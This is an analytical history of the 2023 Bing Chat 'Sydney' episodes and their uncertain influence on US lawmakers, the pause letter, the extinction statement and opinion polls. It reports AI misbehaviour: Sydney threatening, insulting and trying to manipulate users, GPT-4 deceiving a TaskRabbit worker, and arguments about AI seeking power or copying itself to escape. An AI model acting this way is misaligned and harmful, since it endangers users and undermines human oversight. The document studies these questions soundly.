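A few people had become nervous about criticising the chatbot. In *I am scared of posting negative takes about Bing's AI*, Yitz described typing critical tweets and then deleting them, without ever having used Bing Chat. Yitz had read conversations in which the chatbot seemed to get upset when it found what people had written about it, and worried that it or a later AI might retaliate. Yitz called this being "Basilisked", after Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. The fear was embarrassing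 because Yitz had once won money in a role-playing game as the guard who refuses to let a persuasive AI out of its box.

There was some truth in this, since a critical post could turn up in Bing Chat's search results, as von Hagen's had. But the likely result was an insult in a chat window, and only if someone brought up the critic's name. Most people who replied saw little reason to keep quiet. One said worrying about personal punishment was pointless, since a misaligned AI would kill everyone anyway. Another proposed that people who had lost sleep over the chatbot sue Microsoft, mainly to make a careless launch expensive and get the issue into politics.

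Mowshowitz quoted Yitz's post and built a story on it in which a future search engine, no cleverer than Sydney and with no goals, learns from the internet to be nicer to people who praise it. Websites start to flatter it for better rankings, then people become afraid to criticise it, and eventually the public gives it whatever it asks for. He thought this very unlikely, but wanted to show that a system could gain a lot of power without planning anything if people acted on its behalf.

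### Between alarm and dismissal

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written for years about how AI might defeat humanity. On 28 February, he asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether the Sydney episodes were the first signs of what he had warned about, and answered "yes and no". He had no access to the chatbot and relied on tweets and articles.

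He gave three reasons for answering "no". First, the danger he had described comes from training an AI by ambitious trial and error, rewarding whatever gets results, until it develops goals of its own. As far as he could tell, Bing Chat's training left little room for that, and it was more likely "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", though he added that this could be dangerous too. Second, he shared Branwen's guess about RLHF and thought a shortage of it might be easy to fix. Third, Bing Chat didn't remotely threaten a global catastrophe.

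Karnofsky answered "yes" because companies were racing to build ever bigger "digital brains" with very little idea of what went on inside them. A developer could spend a fortune training a model and still have to guess why it was hostile or polite. He expected systems built this way to eventually become powerful enough to defeat humanity if they were turned towards that goal, and he expected that nobody would know what their goals were. Competition might still push companies to rush them to customers.

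This argument holds even if the cause of Bing Chat's behaviour was mundane, such as a skipped step in training, because Microsoft would still have released a product whose behaviour surprised it. But Karnofsky conflated a lack of public information with a lack of understanding. The public had no clear explanation partly because Microsoft and OpenAI wouldn't describe the training, which they could have done in a blog post. His deeper worry was that nobody could have explained the behaviour, even with all the records. The best evidence for that is Kevin Scott's admission that he couldn't explain the chatbot's declaration of love.

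*What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, a newsletter article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is a little calmer. Its author thought there was a small but real chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, but didn't think Bing Chat was an example of what might cause one. The chatbot looked half trained. It ended even its most threatening messages with smiley emojis and often refused to discuss racist topics, so it had evidently learned some of what a good assistant does, but did it badly. If Microsoft had used RLHF, it might have had too little data, poor data, or an inferior version of the method.

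The author was mainly worried about AI systems with misaligned goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and gains power, an argument known as instrumental convergence, and the surest way to keep power could be disastrous for people. The author doubted that Bing Chat had goals in the sense this argument requires. In a footnote, the author admits that it isn't clear what "having goals" means, and counts that vagueness as a reason to doubt the whole argument.

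Hubinger and the newsletter mostly agreed about Bing, although his title called it misaligned and the newsletter said it "isn't a misalignment failure". Hubinger was referring to Bing's behaviour, and the newsletter to its goals.

The article's author also thought Bing Chat was weak evidence of whether companies would release a truly dangerous AI, because companies have more reason to be careful when more is at stake. Microsoft's mistake was closer to selling a buggy video game, such as *Assassin's Creed Unity* in 2014. But Bing Chat did provide evidence that the AI race was heating up and that companies might release systems that weren't ready.

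The comparison with a video game works only if a company can tell which of its systems are dangerous. Scott had said that such behaviour was impossible to discover in the lab. The author acknowledged that someone might build a dangerous system without realising it, but thought this unlikely, though worth taking seriously. Karnofsky was more worried about that possibility.

### Did the publicity help or hurt?

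Several people thought the Sydney episodes could help draw public attention to AI risk. One commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that the public mood had been "unbridled optimism", and that seeing a badly aligned model in action might wake some people up. Another urged the AI safety community not to waste the opportunity. A commenter in a separate forum discussion saw the newspaper headlines as strong evidence that the public could be open to the idea that AI might be harmful.

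Others in that discussion were less sure. They argued that Microsoft and OpenAI had shown they were willing to release risky products quickly, that Google now had a reason to do the same, and that the excitement would bring in more investors. One person imagined the public hearing about misaligned AI a few years later and dismissing it as "that thing with Bing Chat", which Microsoft had shut down. Many users had also found Sydney cute, like a small child having a tantrum, and wanted it back.

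Karnofsky expected Bing Chat to act less strangely over time, and similarly warned that this "might even provide false reassurance", because changing how an AI behaves is easier than knowing what one has built. The sceptic who found Bing Chat scary in expected ways feared that even frightened people would learn the wrong lesson. They might fix its personality and think they had dealt with the danger.

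One reader who later returned to Hubinger's post still considered it important, as a vivid case of a major company releasing a badly misaligned AI after presumably making some effort to align it. About eighteen months after the launch, a follow-up in the same discussion reported that characters resembling Sydney had appeared in other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's own Copilot. Those models may have learned the character from the many Sydney conversations that people had posted online.

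## Did policymakers act on the episodes?

Bing Chat had little visible effect on what American lawmakers did about AI in the first half of 2023. One senator, Michael Bennet, cited its behaviour in a letter to technology companies, and one witness brought it up at a Senate hearing in May. Congress was worried about AI by then, but mainly because of ChatGPT. The two senators who cited the Sydney episodes, Bennet that spring and Josh Hawley in September, treated them as a consumer protection problem, saying companies were rushing out chatbots that weren't safe for children. Neither concluded, as Hubinger and Karnofsky had, that companies were building systems they might one day fail to control.

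### Senator Bennet's letter

On 21 March 2023, the day before the pause letter came out, Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Snap and Google's parent company Alphabet. He worried that they were rushing chatbots into products that children and teenagers use. Drawing on press reports, Bennet (2023) mentioned Bing Chat's declaration of love to Roose, its story about spying through webcams, its abuse of a user and its threat to Lazar.

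Those examples fill only part of one paragraph in a four-page letter. Bennet wrote more about My AI, a chatbot that Snap had launched in late February using OpenAI's technology. My AI advised a Washington Post reporter posing as a 15-year-old boy on how to move Snapchat to a device his parents wouldn't know about. It also gave researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl suggestions for lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. These were much better examples than Sydney for a letter about children, because almost 60% of American teenagers used Snapchat, while Sydney's best-known targets were adult men who worked in journalism and philosophy.

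Bennet argued that anything a chatbot does to adults is likely to be worse for children, who are more impressionable and find it harder to tell fact from fiction. He also cited a government report that 57% of teenage girls had felt persistently sad or hopeless in 2021. His argument is sensible whether or not Bing Chat had any aims of its own.

He asked the companies five sets of questions and gave them until 28 April to answer:

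- What safety features did they have, or plan, for younger users?
- Had they assessed the possible harms to those users before release, and what had they done about them?
- How did they audit the models behind their chatbots, and could the public see the results?
- What data did they collect from younger users, and how long did they keep it?
- How many staff worked on deploying AI responsibly, and how many of those specialised in younger users?

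Bennet's question about audits comes closest to what worried AI safety researchers. But he didn't ask Microsoft why its chatbot had threatened people, or whether the company could prevent a more capable model from doing the same.

The replies didn't impress Bennet much. In an Axios interview published on 2 May, *Sen. Michael Bennet on AI, TikTok and more* (2023), he said that some companies were still thinking the matter through and setting up "bureaucratic ways" to deal with it, while others admitted that they needed outsiders to look at what they were doing. He didn't name the companies in either group. He was "completely unpersuaded" that the industry had any idea how the technology would affect children. Karnofsky had also complained that companies didn't understand what they were releasing, but he meant the models' inner workings rather than their effect on users.

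Bennet told Axios that "freaking out" was the wrong response and that Congress should create an expert agency for digital platforms, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. The idea predated Bing Chat, as Peter Welch, a senator by then, had introduced a bill for such an agency in the House of Representatives the year before. Bennet's newer bill, the ASSESS AI Act, would have had the federal government review its own AI policies, which had little to do with Bing Chat insulting its users.

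### What Congress was doing before and after

Congress was paying attention to AI before most people had heard of Sydney. On 13 February, the day before Roose's conversation, Semafor reported that ChatGPT had left members trying to catch up. "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT," said Don Beyer, a congressman who had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Several committees were planning hearings. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was working on a bill to create a bipartisan commission that would recommend how to regulate AI. The bill would be introduced "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about".

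At that point, members of Congress were mostly worried about privacy, students cheating on their homework, and competition with China. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he spent a surprising amount of time telling colleagues that the biggest risk was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes. Around the time of the Sydney episodes, a Microsoft executive spent a few days in Washington talking to members about the company's new AI products. He told Semafor that this was a year to be curious instead of judgmental.

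By early May, members of Congress were proposing much more. Politico's *It's got everyone's attention* lists Bennet's review, a bill on how federal agencies disclose their use of AI, tough letters to AI companies from Senator Mark Warner, and a vague four-part plan from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Lieu still wanted his commission. The article attributes the rush to ChatGPT and doesn't mention Bing Chat.

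Two items in the article come closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Lieu and Senator Ed Markey had introduced a bill to keep AI from taking control of nuclear weapons. Martin Heinrich, who chaired the Senate's AI caucus, wanted rules quickly because of dangerous "edge cases", such as a chatbot that tells someone how to build a biological weapon. He told Politico that Congress could act now or wait until one of these cases "really bites us in the ass". He was describing a future event, so he evidently didn't count Sydney as one of these cases.

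Several lawmakers said the pause letter had caught their attention, but few wanted a pause, and Warner said that a six-month timeout "doesn't really do anything".

The members who had plans in February mostly had the same plans in May, and when they explained their reasons, they talked about ChatGPT. This comparison can't prove that Sydney had no influence. Sydney could have encouraged members to act, as could GPT-4, My AI or the pause letter, which all came out between the two months.

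Sydney is also unlikely to be the origin of the European Union's AI Act, because the legislation was well under way before the episodes. Semafor reported in February that the European Parliament was expected to vote on a draft in March. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, two parliamentary committees backed draft rules in May. The episodes could still have affected details of the text.

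### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The official transcript of the Senate's first big hearing on chatbots, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that no senator mentioned Bing Chat or Sydney. That hearing is the best place to look for Sydney's influence. A judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's head of privacy and trust. Thirteen senators attended, and the session ran almost three hours. No one from Microsoft testified.

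The senators raised many other subjects. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks by ChatGPT, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs. Amy Klobuchar was worried about elections, because ChatGPT had given her staff a made-up address for a polling place. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay Garth Brooks if a model imitated his songs. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether companies should need a licence. Dick Durbin, Graham and Hawley all asked about liability, in particular whether AI companies were covered by Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

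Most of these questions came from the senators' experience with social media. Blumenthal and several others said that Congress had acted too late on it and mustn't repeat the mistake. That experience probably explains much of how Congress used Sydney. Members already had bills, staff and strong feelings about technology companies harming children, so a story about a nasty chatbot fit their existing concerns. They had nothing similar for the possibility that an AI system might escape its developers' control.

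Some exchanges concerned behavior like Sydney's, but no one mentioned the episodes. Hawley asked whether AI could influence voters, and Altman replied that one of his greatest concerns was the general ability of these models to manipulate and persuade people one on one. Bing Chat, which ran on a model from Altman's company, OpenAI, had tried to do this to Roose three months earlier.

Marcus raised Sydney near the end, when Cory Booker asked him about the power of large companies. "I radically changed the shape of my own life in the last few months," he replied, because of what happened when Microsoft released Sydney. He had expected it to make things up, but not that Microsoft would leave it online after Roose's article, since Microsoft had withdrawn Tay and Meta had withdrawn Galactica once they caused trouble. He said he would have taken Sydney off the market temporarily. In mid-February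 he more or less stopped writing about technical questions, his main subject for a decade, and turned to policy.

Marcus concluded that even if OpenAI had good values, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". Altman (2023) wrote in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company, which conflicts with part of Marcus's argument. But Microsoft didn't need to control OpenAI to put its model in a search engine and keep it there, which was the decision Marcus objected to. Booker didn't follow up on Sydney and went on to ask Altman about the influence of a few rich companies.

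Marcus's advocacy may be the clearest example of the episodes affecting policy, though only indirectly. He was already a well-known scientist, and he said under oath that the episodes led him to become a campaigner. Three months after them, he urged the Senate to create a cabinet-level organisation for AI. It's hard to say how much difference this made, because Bennet and Welch already wanted an agency for digital platforms, and Altman was asking for one to license AI.

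The witnesses also did most of the talking about longer-term dangers. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that he may have been thinking of jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not elaborate. Later he told John Kennedy that the government should test whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, but he was talking about what people might do with AI, on purpose or by accident. Towards the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

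The written answers that followed in June also left out Sydney. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) discussed copyright, teenagers, liability and the design of an agency, and repeated the My AI example about the 13-year-old. Kennedy asked Altman which tests a model has to pass before OpenAI releases it. This was a natural opening to discuss what had gone wrong in February. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied that a safety board reviews models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and that OpenAI uses lessons from early access to improve its safeguards. He did not mention Bing Chat, the most famous early test of GPT-4.

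### Altman's case for releasing AI gradually

Chris Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman answered by explaining why the company releases models at all. He said people and governments need time to understand the technology, and the best time to give them experience of it is "while these systems are still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it to everyone at once would go badly. In his prepared statement, he also said that no company can foresee every way people will use or abuse a model, so it has to release the model to gradually larger groups and learn from what happens.

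The Sydney episodes are decent evidence for this, since Bing Chat failed while it was still weak, and in ways that Microsoft said it couldn't have found in the lab. But learning this way only helps if companies and governments act on what they learn, and the senators didn't ask Altman what OpenAI had changed because of Sydney.

The senators also did not challenge Altman's generous description of GPT-4's testing. He told Hawley that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. That was true of OpenAI's own release on 14 March, but Bing's testers had been using an early version for the last five weeks of that period. A senator who knew this could have asked who had approved Bing's version and whether it had gone through the same tests. The information was public, and Bennet had cited Microsoft's announcement of it in a footnote to his letter.

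Marcus wanted to limit how many people a company could reach without outside review. He said a company might release a model to one million or ten million people and find the problems early, but not to a hundred million. Bing Chat had about a million testers in February, so it would have been under his limit. His other proposal, an agency that could recall released products, might well have covered it. Altman's licensing plan probably wouldn't have, because he told Mazie Hirono that licences were meant for more powerful future models, not for what current ones could do. But he also suggested to Jon Ossoff that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour would be a good threshold for requiring a licence, and on a strict reading that might have included Sydney.

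### Hawley and Microsoft in September

On 12 September 2023, at another hearing of the same subcommittee, a senator finally questioned Microsoft about Roose's conversation. *Senate Hearing 118-154* records Hawley asking Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat, which both men thought was 13. Hawley, who had Roose's article with him, asked what the chatbot would tell a 13-year-old if it had told an adult to leave his wife.

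Smith replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time, and that a journalist had spent two hours on Valentine's Day "ignoring his wife" and trying to break the system. He said Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day and the same thing would not happen again. He added that he didn't want Bing Chat to break up anybody's marriage, and Kennedy responded with a joke.

Smith's answer is fair about Roose but less fair about the repair. Microsoft's caps on chat length took effect three days after the conversation and one day after the article, and they did not change the model itself. If his figure of 20,000 testers is right, Microsoft expanded to more than a million in the eight days after Roose's conversation, which is not very gradual.

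Hawley was objecting to the method Altman had defended in May. Smith said that technology needs real users and that Microsoft could now fix faults in hours or days. Hawley answered that this meant waiting for failures, and that he didn't want any children "to be your guinea pig". Earlier in the hearing, Blumenthal had asked an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia whether AI beyond human control might stop being science fiction, but Hawley kept to the subject of children. Smith offered to discuss the minimum age further but wouldn't commit to raising it, because he didn't want to stop an eighth grader from getting help with algebra.

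## How much did the pause letter, the extinction statement and public worry owe to Sydney?

Sydney probably contributed little to the pause letter, the extinction statement or public worry, judging by what the people involved wrote and said. Neither the letter nor the statement mentions Bing Chat, and the people behind them mostly gave other reasons, above all GPT-4 and the race between AI companies. Microsoft had intensified that race by launching Bing Chat, so the launch seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's strange behaviour. The clearest exception is Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter and later said that Sydney had changed his life. Americans also became more worried about AI in 2023, but most had never used Bing Chat, and so much else happened that spring that nobody can say how much of the worry came from Sydney.

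### What the pause letter asked for and what it cited

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March, the day after Senator Bennet wrote to the AI companies, and released it to the press a week later. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks on AI-generated content. Fortune (2023) explained that watermarks would guard against deepfakes and help expose companies that broke the moratorium.

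The passage in the pause letter that best fits Sydney is the complaint that labs were racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Microsoft was in that position in February, when its chief technology officer couldn't explain why the chatbot had declared its love. But the complaint could apply to any large language model, and the institute didn't cite Bing Chat as an example.

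The institute put its evidence in the footnotes, which don't mention Bing Chat either. The first note lists twelve works on the risks of AI. Eleven came out before 2023, including books by two of the letter's best-known backers, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. The twelfth is a new paper on how language models might affect jobs. Other notes cite interviews with Sam Altman and with DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper in which Microsoft researchers described their experiments with GPT-4.

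The interview with Altman is dated 16 March, four weeks after Roose's column, so the institute was still adding sources after Sydney had been on the front page of the New York Times. It could easily have cited the episodes, but it did not.

An omission like this is only modest evidence. The letter is short, and its authors wanted as many signatures as possible, so they may have avoided an incident that many people found funny. A list of questions and answers that the institute published on 31 March is more informative, because there it did give examples of AI going wrong. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute mentioned three:

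- In 2022, researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons.
- GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, into solving a test meant to keep out bots.
- A person had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

Sydney would have fitted well in this list, but each of the three examples arguably suits the institute's purposes better. In the TaskRabbit incident, a model deceived someone to get something done, whereas Bing Chat never carried out its threats. The suicide was far graver than anything that happened to Sydney's users.

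The same document shows that the pause was a poor remedy for an incident like Sydney. It would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not to products already on the market. Microsoft could have complied fully and kept Bing Chat online, whereas the petitioners in February had wanted it taken down.

The institute's other publications that spring gave similar reasons. Akhil (2023) told subscribers to the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that models were growing quickly while companies cut their ethics and safety staff, and recommended OpenAI's document describing GPT-4's risks. In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) focused more on what AI systems could do than on how rude they were, again citing the TaskRabbit incident and pointing to new plug-ins that let ChatGPT order food or book travel.

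### The reasons organisers and signatories gave

Six months after the letter, Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, explained what he had been trying to accomplish in an interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said AI had progressed much faster than expected. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that a machine with enough language and common knowledge to fool a human was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". He also described "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" among people who kept quiet because they didn't want to be called Luddite scaremongers. He hadn't expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

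That is very close to the fire alarm Mowshowitz had hoped Sydney would be. If the episodes had already made it respectable to worry in public, Tegmark would have had less need to write a letter for the same purpose five weeks later. Sydney may well have added to the anxiety he noticed, but by his account people still weren't voicing it, though he has some reason to emphasise how silent people were before his letter.

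Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom the institute consulted about the text, also wrote in a blog post that April that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that an unexpected acceleration in AI progress had changed his mind. He was particularly concerned that AI systems could now pass for human in conversation. Sydney was good at that, but so was ChatGPT, which far more people had used.

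The institute also consulted Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (CHAI, 2023), published by his research centre, summarised an article in which he explained why hundreds of researchers had signed the pause letter after the launch of GPT-4. Around that time, Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the *Sparks* paper, whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its answers. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." At the end of May, Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether language models could reason or had learned goals of their own.

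Russell's question is about misaligned goals, a problem he had been writing about since well before Bing Chat. He didn't need Sydney to suggest the problem, but Sydney was an obvious reason to ask the question, because a chatbot that kept returning to its love for a married man seemed to want something.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, made the most systematic attempt to find out why people signed the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 early signatories, got contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Their question about why people had signed was open-ended, so anyone moved by Sydney could have said so, but none of the answers they quote mentions Sydney by name.

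Almost none of the signatories who answered had much hope that the letter would bring a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. Their worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data.

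Some of these worries resemble the lessons people drew from Sydney. Several signatories feared that people would become attached to chatbots, and one cited the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, as James Vincent had. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that an engineer with a new kind of bridge wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that companies would see their demos "doing ridiculous things" and "double down on it". Rosman could easily have been thinking of Bing Chat, which Microsoft put on phones less than a week after Roose's column, but he could also have had half a dozen other products in mind.

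The study is too small and informal to rule Sydney out as an influence. Most of the people the students emailed didn't reply, and a short paper can quote only a fraction of what 37 people wrote and said. The students spoke to them in April and May, when GPT-4 and the letter were fresher in their minds than Sydney. Still, it would be odd for them to say so little about a decisive event, so Sydney was probably one minor influence among many for this group.

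Three people on the institute's list of prominent signatories had spoken or written publicly about Sydney. Connor Leahy already ran an AI safety company, so he hardly needed Sydney to persuade him. Sydney is more likely to have influenced Erik Hoel, because he was surprised that Microsoft had released such a chatbot, though he also had broader objections to the technology.

The third is Marcus, whose Senate testimony about Sydney is the only direct evidence. Even he didn't say he signed because of Sydney. But he told the institute he supported a pause because of "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility, widespread adoption, lack of regulation" and many unknowns, which is consistent with his objection to Microsoft leaving the chatbot online.

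### Bing Chat as the start of a race

When people involved in the pause debate mentioned Bing, they usually meant the product launch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, reported the remark on 10 February, before most of the world had heard of Sydney.

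Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for more than twenty years, used the same boast by Nadella in an article for TIME on 29 March as proof of how lightly the industry was taking the danger. "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world," he wrote. It was his only explicit reference to Bing. He hadn't signed the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. So he wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and thought countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

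One passage may allude to Sydney. Yudkowsky wrote that people familiar with these issues would once have agreed to stop using an AI, and stop treating it as property, if it spoke fluently, claimed to be self-aware and demanded human rights. "We already blew past that old line in the sand," he wrote. He could have meant Sydney, which had told Roose that it wanted to be free, or LaMDA, the Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine believed was sentient. He named neither, and he thought that current AIs were probably imitating such talk from their training data. The recent event he described at greatest length was an email from his partner, who had watched GPT-4 "blow away those standardized tests" on the day a child called Nina lost a tooth.

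Struckman and Kupiec also treat Bing as the start of a race, opening their account of why signatories wanted to slow down with Nadella's announcement at the Bing launch that "a race starts today". Anthony Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had expressed a rapidly growing concern about an unregulated race to build more powerful systems.

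Bing Chat may therefore well have influenced the pause letter, which described an "out-of-control race". The case that Sydney's behavior did so is much weaker. Microsoft and Google would have been racing even if Bing Chat had been polite, and the episodes may have made Microsoft look like less of a threat, since both Roose and Ben Thompson lost some of their enthusiasm for Bing as a search engine. The best argument for Sydney's influence is that the episodes made the race look reckless by showing what a company would release to get ahead. That is plausible, and Marcus evidently saw it that way, but it's hard to find other signatories who said so when they explained why they had signed.

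### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May is a single sentence without footnotes, which left little room to mention Sydney. The statement ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a short preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that they hoped to open up discussion.

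Tegmark had the same reason at the end of May, three and a half months after Sydney and two months after his letter. If experts still found these concerns difficult to voice by then, the episodes had done little to make them acceptable.

The statement's signatories were the most prominent group yet to take the risk seriously. They included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading AI companies, along with Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies all of these companies' systems. Microsoft executives also signed, including Kevin Scott, the technology chief, whom Roose had interviewed about Sydney. Nothing Scott said in that interview suggests that Sydney had made him fear extinction.

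Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained the statement in several places without mentioning Bing Chat. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he compared the statement to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the first atomic bomb, and pointed out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Michael Vincent reported for Australia's ABC that Hendrycks wanted the public to know "what the stakes are". In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, Bova (2023) described a list of dangers Hendrycks had sent to CBS, including the use of AI to create exceptionally deadly biological weapons.

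These are arguments for acting before there is any visible warning of disaster, so an embarrassing chatbot wasn't much use to him. Hendrycks also distinguished current problems, such as misinformation, from the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence. Sydney was one of the current problems, and mentioning it might have encouraged people to think that the center was worried about rude chatbots.

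Hinton's reasons are the most interesting because he changed his mind that spring. He left Google and told the New York Times on 1 May that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer believed it. He had thought of Google as a careful steward of the technology, but after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Google was rushing to release its own, and he feared that the competition might be impossible to stop. Here again, the launch mattered rather than the Sydney episodes, because Google would have had to respond to a rival product however it behaved.

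### The rival causes in order

Sydney came in the middle of an unusually crowded six months. The main events that could have prompted the two statements were these:

| Date | Event | Evidence that it influenced the statements |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Rival companies rush to launch similar products, and the pause letter objects to the race |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat to compete with Google | Hinton worries about the competition; Yudkowsky quotes Nadella |
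| 12–17 February | Sydney's conversations become news | Marcus turns to policy and later credits Sydney |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The pause letter names it and cites two reports on it; Tegmark and Russell refer to it |
| 29 March | The pause letter reaches the press | Tegmark believes that it made people readier to speak, two months before the extinction statement |
| 1 May | Hinton explains why he left Google | He signs the extinction statement four weeks later |

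ChatGPT probably did the most to prompt the pause letter, the extinction statement and the public worry. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* traced the rush of competing products to its release. The same article reported critics' complaint that the institute behind the pause letter was putting imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate problems. Those critics would presumably have preferred a letter with more about products like Bing Chat, which had misled and insulted users.

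GPT-4 is the most likely prompt for the pause letter, since the institute built its central request around it. But Sydney isn't an entirely separate cause, because Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. Some signatories who worried about a model "more powerful than GPT-4" were probably picturing a more powerful Sydney. When signatories explained their concerns, though, they talked about GPT-4's test scores, its command of language and the TaskRabbit worker.

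Most of the organisers had also believed in the danger for years. The institute had worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, and Tegmark and Russell had both published books on AI. An event in 2023 could change only how soon they expected trouble and whether they thought the public would listen. Sydney gave them little reason to expect trouble sooner, because it showed a failure of control more than a leap in ability. It could have made them think the public would listen, which is probably the strongest argument for giving it some credit, but neither Tegmark nor Hendrycks made that argument.

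### Did Sydney make the public more worried?

While the episodes were still news, Mowshowitz wrote that "a bunch of people who had not previously freaked out are now freaking out". He named a few of them and mentioned that the investor Paul Graham found the chatbot pretty alarming. These people followed technology closely and had strong opinions about it, so their reactions were weak evidence of how the wider public felt.

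Polls are a better guide, and they show that many Americans were worried before they could have heard of Sydney. Monmouth University interviewed about 800 adults in late January 2023, and 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Monmouth published the poll on 15 February, the day between Roose's conversation and his column, so a reader that week might easily have mistakenly connected the worry with Bing Chat.

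Three other pollsters asked Americans about AI in the same period. The Pew Research Center questioned more than 11,000 adults in each of its surveys, a Reuters/Ipsos poll questioned 4,415, and YouGov ran a large online poll a few days after the press first reported the pause letter.

| When | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 38% more concerned than excited |
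| Late January 2023 | Monmouth | Are you worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence? | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| Early April 2023 | YouGov | Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 9–15 May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% agreed |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew | The same question as in December | 52% more concerned than excited |

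The questions are paraphrased, but even small differences between them matter. The nine-point fall from Monmouth's figure to YouGov's after the Sydney episodes is more likely to reflect wording than a drop in fear of extinction, because more people will say AI "could one day" be a threat than that it "will" end the human race. The Reuters/Ipsos question was about a risk to humanity, which can mean almost anything, including unemployment, so its much higher figure may not show a sharp rise from YouGov's. The Center for AI Safety's press release stated that 61% of Americans thought AI "threatens humanity's future", a phrase from Reuters's headline that is much stronger than the question.

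Pew's polls are the best evidence that public worry about AI really increased, because Pew asked the same question each time. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and had barely changed by December 2022. Eight months later it was up by 14 points. But those eight months include nearly everything in the table of rival causes, as well as the Senate hearing and a Hollywood writers' strike that was partly about the fear of being replaced by AI. The polls can't show how much of the increase, if any, came between Bing Chat's launch and GPT-4's release.

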